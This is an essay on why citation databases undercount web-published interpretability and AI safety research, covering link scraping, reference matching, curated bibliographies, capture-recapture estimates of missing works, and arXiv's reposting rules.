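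The Alignment Forum shares LessWrong's database, so a post that appears on both sites has the same ID. The scraper keeps only the ID from each link, so it doesn't matter which forum Cunningham and colleagues linked to.

The scraper has to pick the right ID from each address. If a post belongs to a series, its address can contain the series' ID followed by the post's ID. A scraper that took the first ID would merge every post in the series into a single work. A comment's address contains both the post's ID and the comment's ID, and a scraper that ignored the comment's ID would count a citation of a reader's comment as a citation of the post.

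Once an address is in its standard form, the scraper can create a provisional record from it, even if no database lists the page. Two papers that link to different copies of Conjecture's report would then both count as citing it.

### Matching references without an address

Some references, such as Adhikari's references to three forum posts, don't include a URL. The scraper has to compare their titles, authors and years with those of works already collected from other papers' links or from the forums' own data.

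Rules written for papers can fail badly at recovering these citations. Guenci, Heibi and colleagues (2025), in *A pipeline for matching bibliographic references with incomplete metadata*, built a system for references that have no DOI in Crossref's data. About 698 million of Crossref's 1.8 billion references lacked one in April 2025, and OpenCitations discards these when it imports the data. The system searches OpenCitations' records for possible matches, gives each candidate points for every detail that agrees, and accepts one that reaches 26 points, or a near miss of 23 or more.

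The next table applies this scoring to a flawless reference to a web page without a DOI and the reference to Conjecture's report with its address left out. The report's title score assumes the system would compute the same similarity, 0.84, as the simple measure used earlier.

| Detail that agrees | Maximum points | Flawless web reference | Reference to Conjecture's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI | 15 | 0 | 0 |
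| Title | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| Author | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Year | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Volume | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Pages | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 48 | 22 | 18 |

Even the flawless reference scores below the threshold, because it has no DOI, volume or page numbers and can't earn the 26 points assigned to those details. The system would therefore still reject references to web pages if OpenCitations added records for them. Users can lower the threshold, but three of the search's four rules for references without a DOI need a volume or page number to find any candidates.

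A scraper for web research could instead accept a match if the titles are at least 0.80 similar, the first authors agree and the years differ by no more than one. This rule would accept the reference to Conjecture's report, but it would also wrongly match a reference to the May 2023 "Circuits Updates" with the July updates, because their titles are nearly the same. The scraper should therefore also reject titles with different months or numbers. It also needs a list that pairs usernames with real names. A person should check any matches that remain uncertain.

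### Merging versions and storing each link

The next step is to merge the web and paper versions of the same work. The two versions of *Toy Models of Superposition*, for example, should share one record that keeps both dates. Someone tracing the history of an idea should use the earlier date, while someone studying how long posts take to become papers needs both.

Conjecture's report has no paper version to merge it with. It is a different work from Cunningham and colleagues' paper, but a loose matching rule might merge them because both have "sparse autoencoders" in the title and Lee Sharkey among the authors. The citing paper, however, has two versions, a preprint and a conference paper. If both contain the reference, the scraper should store only one link.

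It should also store where the link came from and why it accepted the match:

| Field | Stored value |
|---|---|
| Citing work | Cunningham and colleagues, September 2023 (arXiv) and 2024 (ICLR) |
| Cited work | Conjecture's report, December 2022 |
| Title and year as cited | "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders", 2023 |
| Source of the link | Reference list of the paper |
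| Reason for the match | Post ID in the web address |
| Date the citing authors read the page | 10 May 2023 |

Without this information, nobody can later remove the links that one faulty rule produced. OpenAIRE, a European research database, stores some of it. Skarding and Sanda (2026), in *Making the complete OpenAIRE citation graph easily accessible through compact data representation*, show a sample link with the note "Inferred by OpenAIRE" and a trust value of 0.9. Their version reduces each of OpenAIRE's 2.18 billion citation links to a pair of numbers identifying the citing and cited publications. This shrinks the link files from an estimated 1,820 GB to 8 GB, small enough for many more researchers to use, but users can no longer exclude links with a low trust value. A scrape of interpretability research would be tiny in comparison, so there is no need to save space this way.

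### Following references from web pages

Scraping only papers would miss citations, because web pages also cite papers and each other. The easiest pages to process are Transformer Circuits articles with a separate bibliography file in BibTeX, a plain-text format with labelled fields. Each entry has a short key, which the article's code inserts wherever it cites the work. In one of these files, the entry for Distill's *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* includes the authors, year, address and DOI, but the entry for Distill's Circuits thread has no DOI and misspells an author's first name.

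A bibliography file can also contain works the article doesn't cite. Many entries in the same file are about transformers, but one is a study on predicting heart disease risk from retinal images. Some entries may be left over from earlier projects. The scraper should keep only the entries whose keys appear in the article, for the same reason it should prefer a paper's ".bbl" file to its ".bib" file.

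Forum posts rarely have a bibliography file, but their links are easy to extract. LessWrong's documentation, in a copy from September 2026, describes how software can request posts, comments, tags and user pages. The site offers Markdown, a text format that shows each link's address next to the linked words. List requests return at most 100 items. An option to shorten posts leaves out some tables, so a scraper that used it could miss links.

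GraphQL, a language for requesting selected fields from a database, is the older way to get forum data. It suits a scraper that needs only a few fields, such as the title, author and date of every post. At least one version of the shared forum software rejected requests that skipped more than 2,000 results, so it's safer to collect posts by date range. A researcher could also start from an existing collection of post texts.

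LessWrong shows readers which later posts link to a given post. This is the closest thing the forums have to a citation database, but the September 2026 documentation lists no way for software to request these backlinks. The lists may also be incomplete, since LessWrong warned when it introduced the feature that they missed links in some older address formats. A researcher can build a better list by collecting every post, extracting the links, and adding post A to post B's list whenever A links to B. The list can also include links from comments, company pages and papers.

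### Precision and recall

To find out how well the scraper works, people have to read a sample of papers and record the correct links by hand. Comparing the scraper's links with theirs gives its precision, the share of its links that are correct, and its recall, the share of the correct links that it found.

In an invented example, readers find 200 references to web-only works in 50 interpretability papers. The scraper produces 160 links from the same papers, and 152 of them are correct.

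precision = correct links found / all links found = 152/160 = 95%

recall = correct links found / all true links = 152/200 = 76%

Improving one of the two measures usually worsens the other. A looser rule for titles would find some of the 48 missing links but would probably add to the eight wrong ones.

A single recall figure can also be misleading, so it helps to divide the sample:

| References | True links | Correct links found | Recall |
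|---|---|---|---|
| With a web address | 140 | 133 | 95% |
| Without a web address | 60 | 19 | 32% |
| All | 200 | 152 | 76% |

Scraping would recover nearly all the citations to a post that people usually cite with its URL, but it would still miss about two thirds of the citations to a post that they usually cite by title alone. Ranking the two posts by citation count would therefore still be unfair.

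The readers must choose their sample from the papers, not from the scraper's output, because checking the output can reveal wrong links but not missing ones, so it measures precision but not recall. It's best if they haven't seen the scraper's results, since they may then overlook the same references it missed. The recall figure applies only to the kind of document they sampled, so forum posts would need a separate sample. It also doesn't account for citations in papers that the researcher never collected.

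### Results from comparable projects

*OARelatedWork* (2024) describes a dataset of the sections in which papers discuss earlier research. Its builders took most of their citation links from Semantic Scholar and Microsoft Academic Graph, then used their own search program to look for more. The program added 11.6 million links, an increase of 0.6%. The team checked 50 of its results by hand and found 47 correct, a precision of 94%, though with such a small sample the true figure could plausibly be from 84% to 98%. At 94%, about 700,000 of the new links would be wrong. The check doesn't measure recall, the share of findable references that the program found.

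Guenci and colleagues measured their system's recall on 112 documents from 27 disciplines, whose references other researchers had annotated by hand. The system found 75.7% of the references it could have matched. (The paper's discussion gives 79.0%, but the published counts support the lower figure.) On Crossref's less complete data for 100 of the same documents, recall was 69.4% when the system could search by DOI and 58.3% when it couldn't.

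The 58.3% figure is the most relevant to web research, but it is probably too optimistic. All the references in the test had DOIs, because the team needed them to check the answers. References that really lack a DOI are likely to lack other details too, and references to web pages usually have no volume or page number.

The system also scored 100% on precision in all three tests, but this result means very little. The evaluation counted a match as wrong only if it led to one of six DOIs absent from OpenCitations, and the system was very unlikely to return any of them because it searches OpenCitations for its matches. A match to some other, unrelated paper would normally not have been counted as an error. The system's strict rules may well produce few errors, but these tests can't measure how many.

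None of these projects aimed at blog posts, so we can't use their figures to predict how well a scrape of interpretability research would work. But the figures suggest that a scrape would miss many references that lack an identifier or web address.

### Dead pages, navigation links and later edits

Addresses are the most useful part of a reference to a web page, but they stop working. In *Refcat*, Czygan, Holzmann and Newbold (2021) extracted 25.4 million web links from reference lists for the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves copies of web pages. The archive had a successfully saved copy for 19% of them, or 56.3% counting saved redirects and server errors, which may not contain the cited text. Some of the remaining addresses probably never worked, because the extraction software can damage an address while reading it from a PDF.

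The team then tested 364,415 of the links that had a good archived copy to see whether the original pages were still online. About 16% no longer loaded properly. The rate for all cited web pages could be higher, since this sample contained only pages that had worked when the archive saved them.

If ten papers give the same dead address, the scraper can still count ten citations of the missing page. But without a saved copy, it can't extract the page's own references and has to take the title and author from the papers that cite it. A page that still loads can be a worse problem if its owner has replaced the text, because the scraper would then attach the citations to the wrong content.

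Many links on web pages aren't citations. The home page of the Transformer Circuits Thread links to every article on the site, and Anthropic's company page for *A Mathematical Framework* links to that article. If the scraper counted these links, every article would start with a few citations from its own publisher. It should ignore menus, tables of contents, tags and links to the next post in a series, and keep links in the body text.

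Even links in the body need judgement, because one may support a claim while another leads to a definition, a job advertisement or the author's previous post. The scraper can save the sentence around each link so that a person or a classifier can sort the links later. The people who label the sample may disagree about which links are citations, so they need a written rule. Without one, the precision figure would partly reflect their disagreements.

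Edits made after publication can make a post's scraped text and links misleading. A scraper that downloads nostalgebraist's logit lens post today gets only the revised text, even if the citing paper is older than the revisions. One revision added a link to new code, so if the scraper dates every link by the day the post first appeared, a post from 2020 seems to cite code from 2021. Two posts later edited to link to each other would form a loop, which main path analysis can't handle. Saved copies from different dates can show roughly when a link first appeared, so the scraper should store that date separately from the post's.

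### Combining citation databases

Merging existing databases takes much less work than scraping. Fang and Evans (2025) did this in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, a study of how scientific papers influence later research. They matched works in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex by DOI, then added the citation links that only OpenAlex had. This added 222 million links to Semantic Scholar's 2.54 billion, an increase of 8.7%, but the share of papers with no references fell only from 59.1% to 56.1%.

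Some papers gained links, but more than half still have no references. Some of these never had any, and the two databases probably miss the references of many others for the same reason.

If neither Semantic Scholar nor OpenAlex has a record for a forum post, a merged database will have no record of it and no citations to it. The two databases share many sources, including Crossref and arXiv, so an article missing from one is likely to be missing from the other. Suppose that, of 100 web articles, one database lacks 60 and the other lacks 70. If the gaps were unrelated, about 42 articles would be missing from both. Because of the shared sources, the number is probably closer to 60, the highest it could be.

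Fang and Evans's method also depends on DOIs. Even if both databases had a record for a page without a DOI, the method would not recognise the two records as the same work. This problem can also affect ordinary papers. According to Guenci and colleagues, DOIs accounted for over 80% of the matches between databases in *Large-scale comparison of bibliographic data sources*, and the rest came from comparing other details.

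*Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, uses a simpler method: it takes the higher of the OpenAlex and Crossref citation counts for each paper. OpenAlex had the higher count for about 59% of 120,323 papers, Crossref had it for about 7%, and the two were equal for about 25%. The rest had no count in one of the two databases. Taking the higher count recovers fewer citations than merging the citation links. For example, if OpenAlex lists 154 citing papers and Crossref lists 100, 20 of which are missing from OpenAlex, the higher count is 154 but the merged list has 174. Neither method finds any citations for a work that is missing from both databases.

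Researchers sometimes use a merged database to check whether missing data affected their results. Fang and Evans recalculated their historical trends this way and found a similar pattern, which is good evidence that the trends don't depend on links found in only one database. Works missing from both databases could still affect the results, and for interpretability these could include some of the most influential articles.

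### What Refcat does differently

Refcat, the citation graph that the Internet Archive released in 2021, is better suited than OpenAlex to tracking citations of web research because it keeps references to works it has no record of. It puts matched and unmatched references in the same searchable index. The bakers' report could therefore still appear in the nutritionist's reference list, and the Refcat team could try to match it again later.

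Czygan and colleagues also store the source of each link and the rule that produced it. Of the graph's 1.32 billion links, about 935 million came from Crossref with a matching DOI, and about 49 million came from a rule that compares author lists. If that rule proved unreliable, a user could remove only its links. The matching process first collects possible matches generously to improve recall, then checks them strictly to protect precision.

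The graph also has about 1.4 million links from English Wikipedia to scholarly works and about 20 million links to books in Open Library, the archive's book catalogue. It can therefore include citations made by web pages, at least those on Wikipedia.

Refcat had 257 million links that were missing from OpenCitations' older index of links between DOIs, but it lacked 141 million links that the index had. At least 151 million of Refcat's additional links were between records from a single provider of biodiversity data, so they would be no use for studying AI research.

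Although the graph was designed more broadly, 98.5% of the links in its 2021 release connect one DOI to another. The matching software required a title for any reference without an identifier, so it couldn't match a reference that consisted only of a web address. The reference data included 25.4 million web links, but Czygan and colleagues had added them to the graph only as a prototype. They wrote that a full version would first require cleaning and standardizing the addresses.

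## Recovering documents by hand curation and estimating what is still missing

Link scraping starts from citations, so it can't find a forum post that nobody cites, but a person who knows the post can add it to a list. In hand curation, people decide by stated rules which works belong in a collection, then correct the titles, authors and dates. The collections described here cover AI safety, which includes much but not all interpretability research.

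### Choosing works one at a time

*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020) lists research on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), AI powerful enough to change society on a very large scale. Riedel and Deibel wanted to help donors compare safety organisations and to give later projects a base to build on. They classified more than 1,500 items and kept about 930.

They tried to be complete for only about 360 of these, which were papers, books, reports and other conventionally formatted works from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations with an explicit interest in safety. They emailed the organisations, almost all of which replied, and searched the reference lists of review articles. The other 570 or so items were older works, works from elsewhere and web pages, categories they covered only in part.

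To qualify, a work had to address the safety of transformative AI, be motivated by that problem and be written for other researchers. The quality threshold for papers was low enough that anything arXiv would accept passed. A web page also had to be well known in the community, because the curators couldn't document every post.

The database had 358 web items, of which 161 were forum posts: 106 from the Alignment Forum, 38 from LessWrong and 17 from the Effective Altruism Forum. It included roughly one in twenty of the posts on the Alignment Forum by 2021. Riedel described the selection of web content as "pretty random", and the curators left that content out of their statistics.

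Including blog posts reversed the apparent trend in technical safety research at the 17 organisations. Their conventionally formatted papers fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, a drop that Riedel and Deibel couldn't explain, but the total with blog posts rose from 125 to 161. Riedel and Deibel didn't trust the rise, since a post is usually a smaller piece of work than a paper and they had collected posts haphazardly.

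### Getting citation counts for the list

Riedel and Deibel kept the database in Zotero, a program for managing references. A plugin looked up each work in Google Scholar and stored its citation count. If the plugin found nothing, a curator looked up the count by hand. Curators also replaced the count by hand in a couple of cases where the plugin had matched the wrong paper. Each count had a code showing whether it came from the plugin or a person, so later users could check the two kinds separately.

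Google Scholar blocks programs that send too many requests, and the plugin saved only the total number of citations, without dates. The curators therefore couldn't tell how many citations a 2016 paper had gained in its first year, which they needed to compare it fairly with a 2020 paper.

The forum posts had no citation counts. Riedel wrote that such posts don't collect citations in Google Scholar and suggested using comments and upvotes to find the notable ones. His claim about Google Scholar is probably too broad, because it can create a "[CITATION]" entry from references alone. Curation gave the posts records, but the citation counts still came from a database built around papers.

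### Collecting whole sites

For *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) copied entire sites instead of choosing individual posts. They began the work at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people new to the field, according to *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*. They collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 28,259 LessWrong posts, leaving out only event announcements. They also collected 1,326 pages from blogs and personal sites, 494 transcripts of talks and interviews, and 49 Distill articles. Their sources did not include the Transformer Circuits Thread.

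They still had to choose which arXiv papers to include. They started with Riedel and Deibel's list and added works from two other bibliographies and a newsletter, along with articles they had found themselves, for a total of 707 papers.

Their analysis covered only the arXiv papers and the Alignment Forum posts. They used the LessWrong posts as a baseline because most of that forum is about other subjects. Interpretability posts that appeared only on LessWrong are therefore in the files but not in the results. The results also exclude the Distill articles. The team thought a strong bias was unlikely because authors often announce blog posts and reports on the Alignment Forum.

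The combined output of the two platforms grew from fewer than 20 articles in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. The forum opened in 2018, so some of this growth may be discussion that previously took place elsewhere.

To find subfields, the team used a model called SPECTER to convert each work's title and abstract into 768 numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. Posts often have no abstract, so the team used their first two to five paragraphs instead. A standard algorithm then sorted the works into five groups, which the team named agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment, based partly on who had published most in each. Interpretability was not a separate group, and the team acknowledged that choosing five groups was partly subjective.

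Theoretical work was mostly on the Alignment Forum and applied work mostly on arXiv, so a curator who covers only one of the two will miss particular kinds of research as well as many documents.

### Letting a model decide

Kirchner and colleagues noticed that the number of arXiv papers in their collection dropped sharply after 2019 and suspected that they were missing recent ones. They trained a classifier to distinguish the 707 papers that people had selected from 1,679 others that those papers cited, then applied it to arXiv's artificial intelligence section. They added the 4,621 papers that scored above 75%, more than six times the number selected by hand.

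The classifier had an AUC of 0.75 in testing, which means it would score a random safety paper above a random non-safety paper three times out of four. Guessing would give 0.5. Safety papers are rare in a general AI collection, so this result is a weak basis for adding thousands of papers, though Kirchner and colleagues call it good. Suppose that 1,000 of 50,000 papers are relevant, and that a classifier accepts 70% of the relevant papers and 5% of the rest. It would accept 700 relevant papers and 2,450 irrelevant ones, so only 22% of its additions would be relevant.

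If the curators had overlooked a safety paper that one of their 707 papers cited, that paper became a negative example in the training data. The classifier could then learn to repeat their omissions.

Another test, in *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021), a set of 11 classification tasks, used Riedel and Deibel's own decisions. Language models and crowd workers received written instructions and 50 labelled examples, then judged whether items in the database counted as TAI safety research. They were scored on F1, which combines precision and recall into one number, averaged over the two possible answers. The crowd workers scored 0.609 and GPT-3, a 2020 language model, scored 0.656. Giving every item the more common answer scored 0.344.

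Models improved quickly after these results. A year later, the method in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) beat the crowd workers on average over the 11 tasks. But a better model can't remove all the disagreement if the rule is unclear. Alex and colleagues attribute the crowd workers' low score to their lack of expertise in AI safety. To find out how much of the disagreement comes from the rule, two experts would have to label the same items separately and compare their answers.

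In 2026, the forum user Corm began a much larger project, described in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, in which Anthropic's Claude did most of the reading. Claude first found about 350 papers by searching for safety papers and existing lists of them. Corm then collected roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of these. Claude picked out about 3,000 that it was confident were AI safety research, read them, and recorded a summary, tags, authors and year for each. The database now has close to 4,000 papers.

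Corm acknowledges that this method favours the topics of the first 350 papers and underrepresents blog posts. A post can enter at the second step only if a database has stored its outgoing references, and no database has done this for most posts. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* named the Transformer Circuits Thread and Distill as gaps. Corm found that the database lacked two of the Thread's articles that had arXiv versions, and apparently everything from Distill.

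The first search turned up a couple of forum posts, but Corm hadn't found a systematic way to collect more. An update to the post describes a plan to add LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and blogs, starting from code that volunteers wrote to extend Kirchner and colleagues' dataset. This was still only a plan in a copy of the post from September 2026.

Corm doesn't report an error rate for Claude's decisions. Checking the accepted papers would reveal wrong inclusions, but finding wrong rejections requires checking a sample of the roughly 5,000 rejected papers. If people read 200 of those and found ten that belonged, the database would be missing about 250 papers. Interpretability papers may be especially likely to be rejected, because many describe how a network works without mentioning safety.

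### Unclear boundaries and personal networks

Riedel and Deibel excluded a paper if its authors would probably have written it even without concern about transformative AI. They admitted that judging motivation is subjective. They also called interpretability a borderline topic, whose papers can dominate a citation ranking because they have a wider audience. Even a complete list under their rule would therefore omit many interpretability papers.

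A researcher challenged the results in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*. The database included AugMix, a 2019 paper led by Dan Hendrycks, but not another paper he had led that year, which had four times as many citations. Both are about making image recognition reliable. The commenter said the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind, one of the 17 organisations. He worried that the method disadvantaged doctoral students who had no such connection.

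Riedel agreed that it was unfair to researchers outside the organisations. He said the bias favoured small safety organisations over large ones because the small ones were more likely to answer emails. He added the paper but expected to remove it at the next review, along with most of DeepMind's work on similar topics. Being consistent would have meant leaving relevant papers out of the database, but neither curator had the expertise to judge each paper's importance.

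They had also tried consulting experts and following citations from paper to paper, but these methods found too few new papers per hour. When time is limited, a curator finds more by asking people who already keep lists, but independent bloggers usually don't keep them. One reader who asked Corm whether the database included LessWrong posts also suggested listing authors whose work it should cover. This finds good posts quickly, but it favors authors in that reader's network.

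### Keeping a list up to date

Riedel called the database a "personal side project, not my day job". It covered work up to December 2020, and readers later asked under the post whether there would be another update. The curators had suggested that a graduate student could maintain it for a year. They had also licensed the data for reuse, which let Kirchner and colleagues build on it.

Kirchner and colleagues planned regular updates too. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant programme, supported two of the five authors. Volunteers connected with StampyAI, a project that answers questions about AI safety, now maintain the successor, the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*. A 2024 copy lists 14,271 items, fewer than the original because it includes only selected LessWrong posts, but it adds the Transformer Circuits Thread. It also has fields for DOIs and the titles in a work's bibliography, which would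 help with extracting citation links.

An August 2024 snapshot of the file history for StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* shows no upload for nine months. In the discussion of Corm's project, a maintainer wrote that the public copy was out of date and recommended using the code that generates it instead. The maintainer also admitted being the main bottleneck and hoped to return to the work.

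Software can collect new posts from a known site with little labour, but a person still has to notice when a site changes its layout, a new company starts publishing, or a post becomes a paper.

### Estimating the total from two lists

A curator can't count the documents she has missed, but she can estimate their number by checking how many documents on her list also appear on a second list. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish appear in the next.

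Suppose two curators separately list web articles on interpretability. The first finds 300 and the second finds 200, of which 60 are also on the first list. The first curator therefore found 60 of the second curator's 200 articles, or 30%. If the second list is a fair sample of the whole, then the first list contains about 30% of all such articles, and the total is 300/0.30 = 1,000. In general:

estimated total = (size of list one × size of list two) / overlap

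Together the lists contain 300 + 200 − 60 = 440 different articles, so about 560 of the estimated 1,000 are missing from both. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain. If the true total were 1,000, the overlap would usually fall between about 49 and 71, which would give estimates of the total from roughly 850 to 1,220.

Khabsa and Giles (2014), in *The Number of Scholarly Documents on the Public Web*, applied this method to Google Scholar and Microsoft Academic Search, which has since closed. They couldn't download either collection, so they chose 150 papers from 15 fields and compared the citing documents each engine listed. Microsoft's engine had 41.8% of those listed by Google Scholar. It held about 47.8 million documents in English, so the estimated total number of English scholarly documents on the public web was 47.8 million/0.418, or about 114 million. Google Scholar had about 87%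 of them.

They describe 114 million as a lower bound, because a document in one search engine is more likely than average to be in the other. They also counted only papers, theses, books, technical reports and working papers, so the estimate excludes blog posts.

### Lists from the same community

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make an article more likely to be on the other. Two curators who read the same forums will break this assumption even if they work separately, because both will find the popular articles.

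Suppose again that there are 1,000 articles, 400 of them well known and 600 obscure. The first curator finds 240 well-known articles and 60 obscure ones, and the second finds 160 and 40. If the overlap within each group is what chance would produce, both curators find 240 × 160/400 = 96 of the same well-known articles and 60 × 40/600 = 4 of the same obscure ones. The total overlap is 100, so the estimated total is 300 × 200/100 = 600 articles. The curators have found 400 between them, so they would conclude that they had missed 200 when they had actually missed 600.

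Copying has a similar effect. In *Recapture or Precapture*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) studied lists of people, where one service often refers its clients to another. They call someone who reaches the second list by referral "precaptured", because the second appearance gives no information about how many people are on neither list. An article that one curator copies from another is precaptured too.

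The table compares these cases and another in which the curators fail to notice that some articles are on both lists. The true total is 1,000 in every case.

| Second curator's method | List one | List two | Overlap | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches independently | 300 | 200 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Knows the same popular articles | 300 | 200 | 100 | 600 |
| Searches independently, then copies 100 more from list one | 300 | 300 | 160 | 563 |
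| Searches independently, but 20 matches go unnoticed because the titles differ | 300 | 200 | 40 | 1,500 |

Copying is easy to correct for if the curators record where each article came from. Removing the 100 copied articles brings the estimate back to 1,000. Shared tastes are much harder to correct for, because no record shows which articles the second curator would have found with different friends.

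The real lists repeatedly draw on one another. Kirchner and colleagues started their arXiv selection from Riedel and Deibel's database, volunteers extended Kirchner's dataset, and Corm searched for existing lists and plans to use the volunteers' code. Applying the formula to any two of these lists would probably give a total that is much too low. The formula also gives no answer when two lists have no overlap, as with a list of arXiv papers and a list of web-only posts.

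A third list can help detect dependence. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of disease statistics, recommends at least three sources for this reason. But Jones and colleagues show that three may not be enough. They used records of drug treatment, arrests and probation to estimate the number of people in England with a serious drug problem. The records included 192,551 people. Four statistical models fitted the overlaps between the records perfectly, yet their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. The researchers couldn't tell from the data which model was right, so they had to reason from how people moved between the services.

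For interpretability, the best pair of lists would probably come from curators in different communities, such as an academic language researcher and a regular forum reader. They would need the same written definition of what to include, because otherwise a difference in scope would look like a gap in coverage. They would also need to search without seeing each other's lists.

Estimating is simpler for the forums, because software can collect every public post. A researcher could draw 200 of the 2,138 Alignment Forum posts at random and read them. If 40 were about interpretability, the forum would have about 430 such posts, with a 95% range of roughly 310 to 550. She could then check how many of the 40 appear in a given database to estimate the database's coverage without a second list. This doesn't work for personal sites and company pages, because nobody has a complete list of them.

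## Making web research indexable, and whether it should count

Authors and publishers can prevent many of these gaps when they publish, usually with less work than a scraper or curator would need later. No single step fixes all four failures that can make a database miss a citation.

| Step | What it repairs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Post a version on arXiv | The work gets a record, and databases get a reference list they can read | References that give only the web address may not match |
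| Register a DOI | The work can get a record without a PDF | Its own references stay missing unless the publisher deposits them |
| Supply a PDF | Software can read the references, and the author can ask Semantic Scholar for a record | The database may reject the file |
| Add metadata tags to the page | Google Scholar can identify the title, authors and date | Databases that never visit the page gain nothing |
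| Give a recommended citation | Fewer references fail to match | A work without a record still has nothing to match |
| Keep one title across versions | Databases can merge the versions | Later edits can still confuse readers |

The last three steps take minutes. Google Scholar's crawler looks for tags in a page's code that state the title, authors, publication date and PDF address. Without these tags, it has to infer the details from the page's layout. A recommended citation gives readers the same kind of information in a form they can copy. Cunningham and colleagues might have cited Conjecture's report correctly if they had copied a ready-made reference from the page.

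### Getting a DOI

Distill registered its articles with Crossref itself, which makes sense for a journal but is a lot to ask of a blogger. Bloggers can get DOIs through an intermediary instead. Rogue Scholar opened in 2023 to archive science blogs and give each post a DOI. The Open Science Framework (OSF), a free site for research materials, also issues DOIs. Some universities provide them to their own researchers. The Stanford Digital Repository, for instance, advertises immediate DOIs to Stanford authors whose papers arXiv now turns away.

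A DOI doesn't guarantee that people will see a post's record. OpenAlex recently added DataCite, the agency many repositories use for DOIs, as a source, but Borrego and Urbano explain that material from DataCite and institutional repositories makes up OpenAlex's optional extension. Anyone searching only the standard collection could therefore miss a post with a repository DOI. A DOI also leads to a dead page if the publisher moves the article and doesn't update the address.

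DOIs would be especially useful for posts that change. If nostalgebraist had registered the 2020 and 2021 versions of the logit lens post separately, readers could tell which version a citation refers to.

### What arXiv accepts in computer science

arXiv repairs the most failures at once, but it doesn't take everything. Volunteer moderators check each submission before it appears. They don't review the research as a journal would, but they can decline work that they find unoriginal, carelessly prepared or of little interest to researchers.

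*Policies for specific content types*, a page on arXiv's site, lists what arXiv typically refuses, including opinion pieces, proposals for future research and "very short work". Many of Anthropic's monthly updates would probably count as very short work. The page also rules out lecture notes that only teach standard material, so a beginner's guide to interpretability would have trouble getting accepted too.

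arXiv accepts short comments on other papers, but a comment normally has to identify the original by its arXiv number or, in rare cases, its DOI. *A Mathematical Framework* appears to have neither, so a short comment on it could not meet this requirement. A full paper about it would not face this obstacle.

In October 2025, arXiv tightened its rules for review articles and position papers in computer science. They must now pass peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will consider them, according to its notice *Attention Authors* (2025). 404 Media quotes arXiv's explanation that language models have made papers without new results "fast and easy to write". The Decoder reports that arXiv never officially accepted either type, though moderators used to let some through, and that the change doesn't affect ordinary research papers. A forum post reporting an experiment is therefore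 still eligible, but Google DeepMind's essay on pragmatic interpretability would probably count as a position paper and need to pass peer review first.

Until January 2026, an email address at a research institution was often enough for a first submission to arXiv. New authors now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field. This is harder to get for an independent blogger than for a doctoral student with a helpful supervisor, and the blogger is also less likely to have another route into the databases.

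arXiv also limits each author to two new submissions a month. Someone with 21 old articles to repost would need 11 months, unless co-authors shared the work.

### The argument for reposting

In August 2022, members of the Alignment Forum debated whether more of its posts belonged on arXiv. Supporters argued that papers on arXiv reach people who don't read the forum, because they appear in Google Scholar and in newsletters that cover new preprints. These papers also collect visible citations, which attract more readers. Supporters added that academics find a preprint easier to cite than a post, and that a dated paper protects an author's claim to an idea that someone else later develops.

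Supporters wanted substantial studies and long reports on arXiv, not every post. One example was Ajeya Cotra's report on when transformative AI might arrive, which was not there. Joe Carlsmith's report on the risk from power-seeking AI had reached arXiv more than a year after he published it. One participant who used to write evidence summaries for governments and companies said those summaries almost always left out anything missing from Google Scholar and the publication repositories. Being left out is a practical loss even for an author who doesn't care about citation counts.

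The evidence that reposting to arXiv increases citations was thinner. One paper about Goodhart's law (the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim at it) grew out of a forum post. It received seven citations in its first year on arXiv and about 50 more afterwards. Google had indexed no citations of two later papers by the same author. Nobody can tell how many citations the original posts would have received on their own, and people probably choose their best posts to turn into papers.

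The main objection was the work involved. A mathematician with 28 papers on arXiv said that submitting one took him less than 15 minutes, but he was starting with finished papers. Another author spent under 20 hours writing a forum post and then logged 89 hours converting it into a paper, and a colleague added perhaps 20 to 60 more. They improved the work by expanding the text and adding figures and references, but some of the time went to adjusting the style and margins, which didn't improve it.

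Dan Hendrycks, who had published on arXiv, wanted a stricter standard. He suggested as a rule of thumb that a post that had taken less than 300 hours of work should probably stay off arXiv, and he warned that automatically exported posts would annoy the moderators. His threshold is arbitrary, and the Goodhart paper might have failed it, but his worry was reasonable. If forum authors had sent arXiv a stream of half-finished ideas, moderators could have become suspicious of the good ones too.

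Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum wrote a detailed post on grokking, in which a network suddenly learns a general rule long after it has memorised its training examples. Others had considered the post an obvious candidate for arXiv, but when Nanda submitted a PDF of it, arXiv rejected it. He paid about $200 to have it converted to LaTeX, and arXiv rejected that version too, without an explanation. The research reached arXiv in January 2023 as a rewritten paper with three more authors and a new title, so software that matches titles would not connect it to the post.

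ArXiv also rejected another series of posts, an introduction to AI safety for systems that resemble brains, even after its author hired someone to format it. He put it on OSF instead. He did not know whether the reason was the layout, the informal tone or the subject.

### Losing the interactive figures

An interactive article also loses its interactive figures on arXiv, whose *Submission Guidelines* accept figures only in static formats such as JPEG and PDF. The guidelines forbid leaving a figure out and linking to it on another site, so the author has to replace each interactive diagram with at least one static picture. They don't forbid linking to the full version as well. A single picture may do little more than illustrate a diagram that lets readers inspect thousands of features.

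Putting a web article on arXiv creates a second version, and somebody has to keep the two consistent. arXiv asks authors to correct a paper by replacing it, which keeps the same number and avoids creating another record, but the web page has no such rule. The two versions also need the same title, or a database may not merge them.

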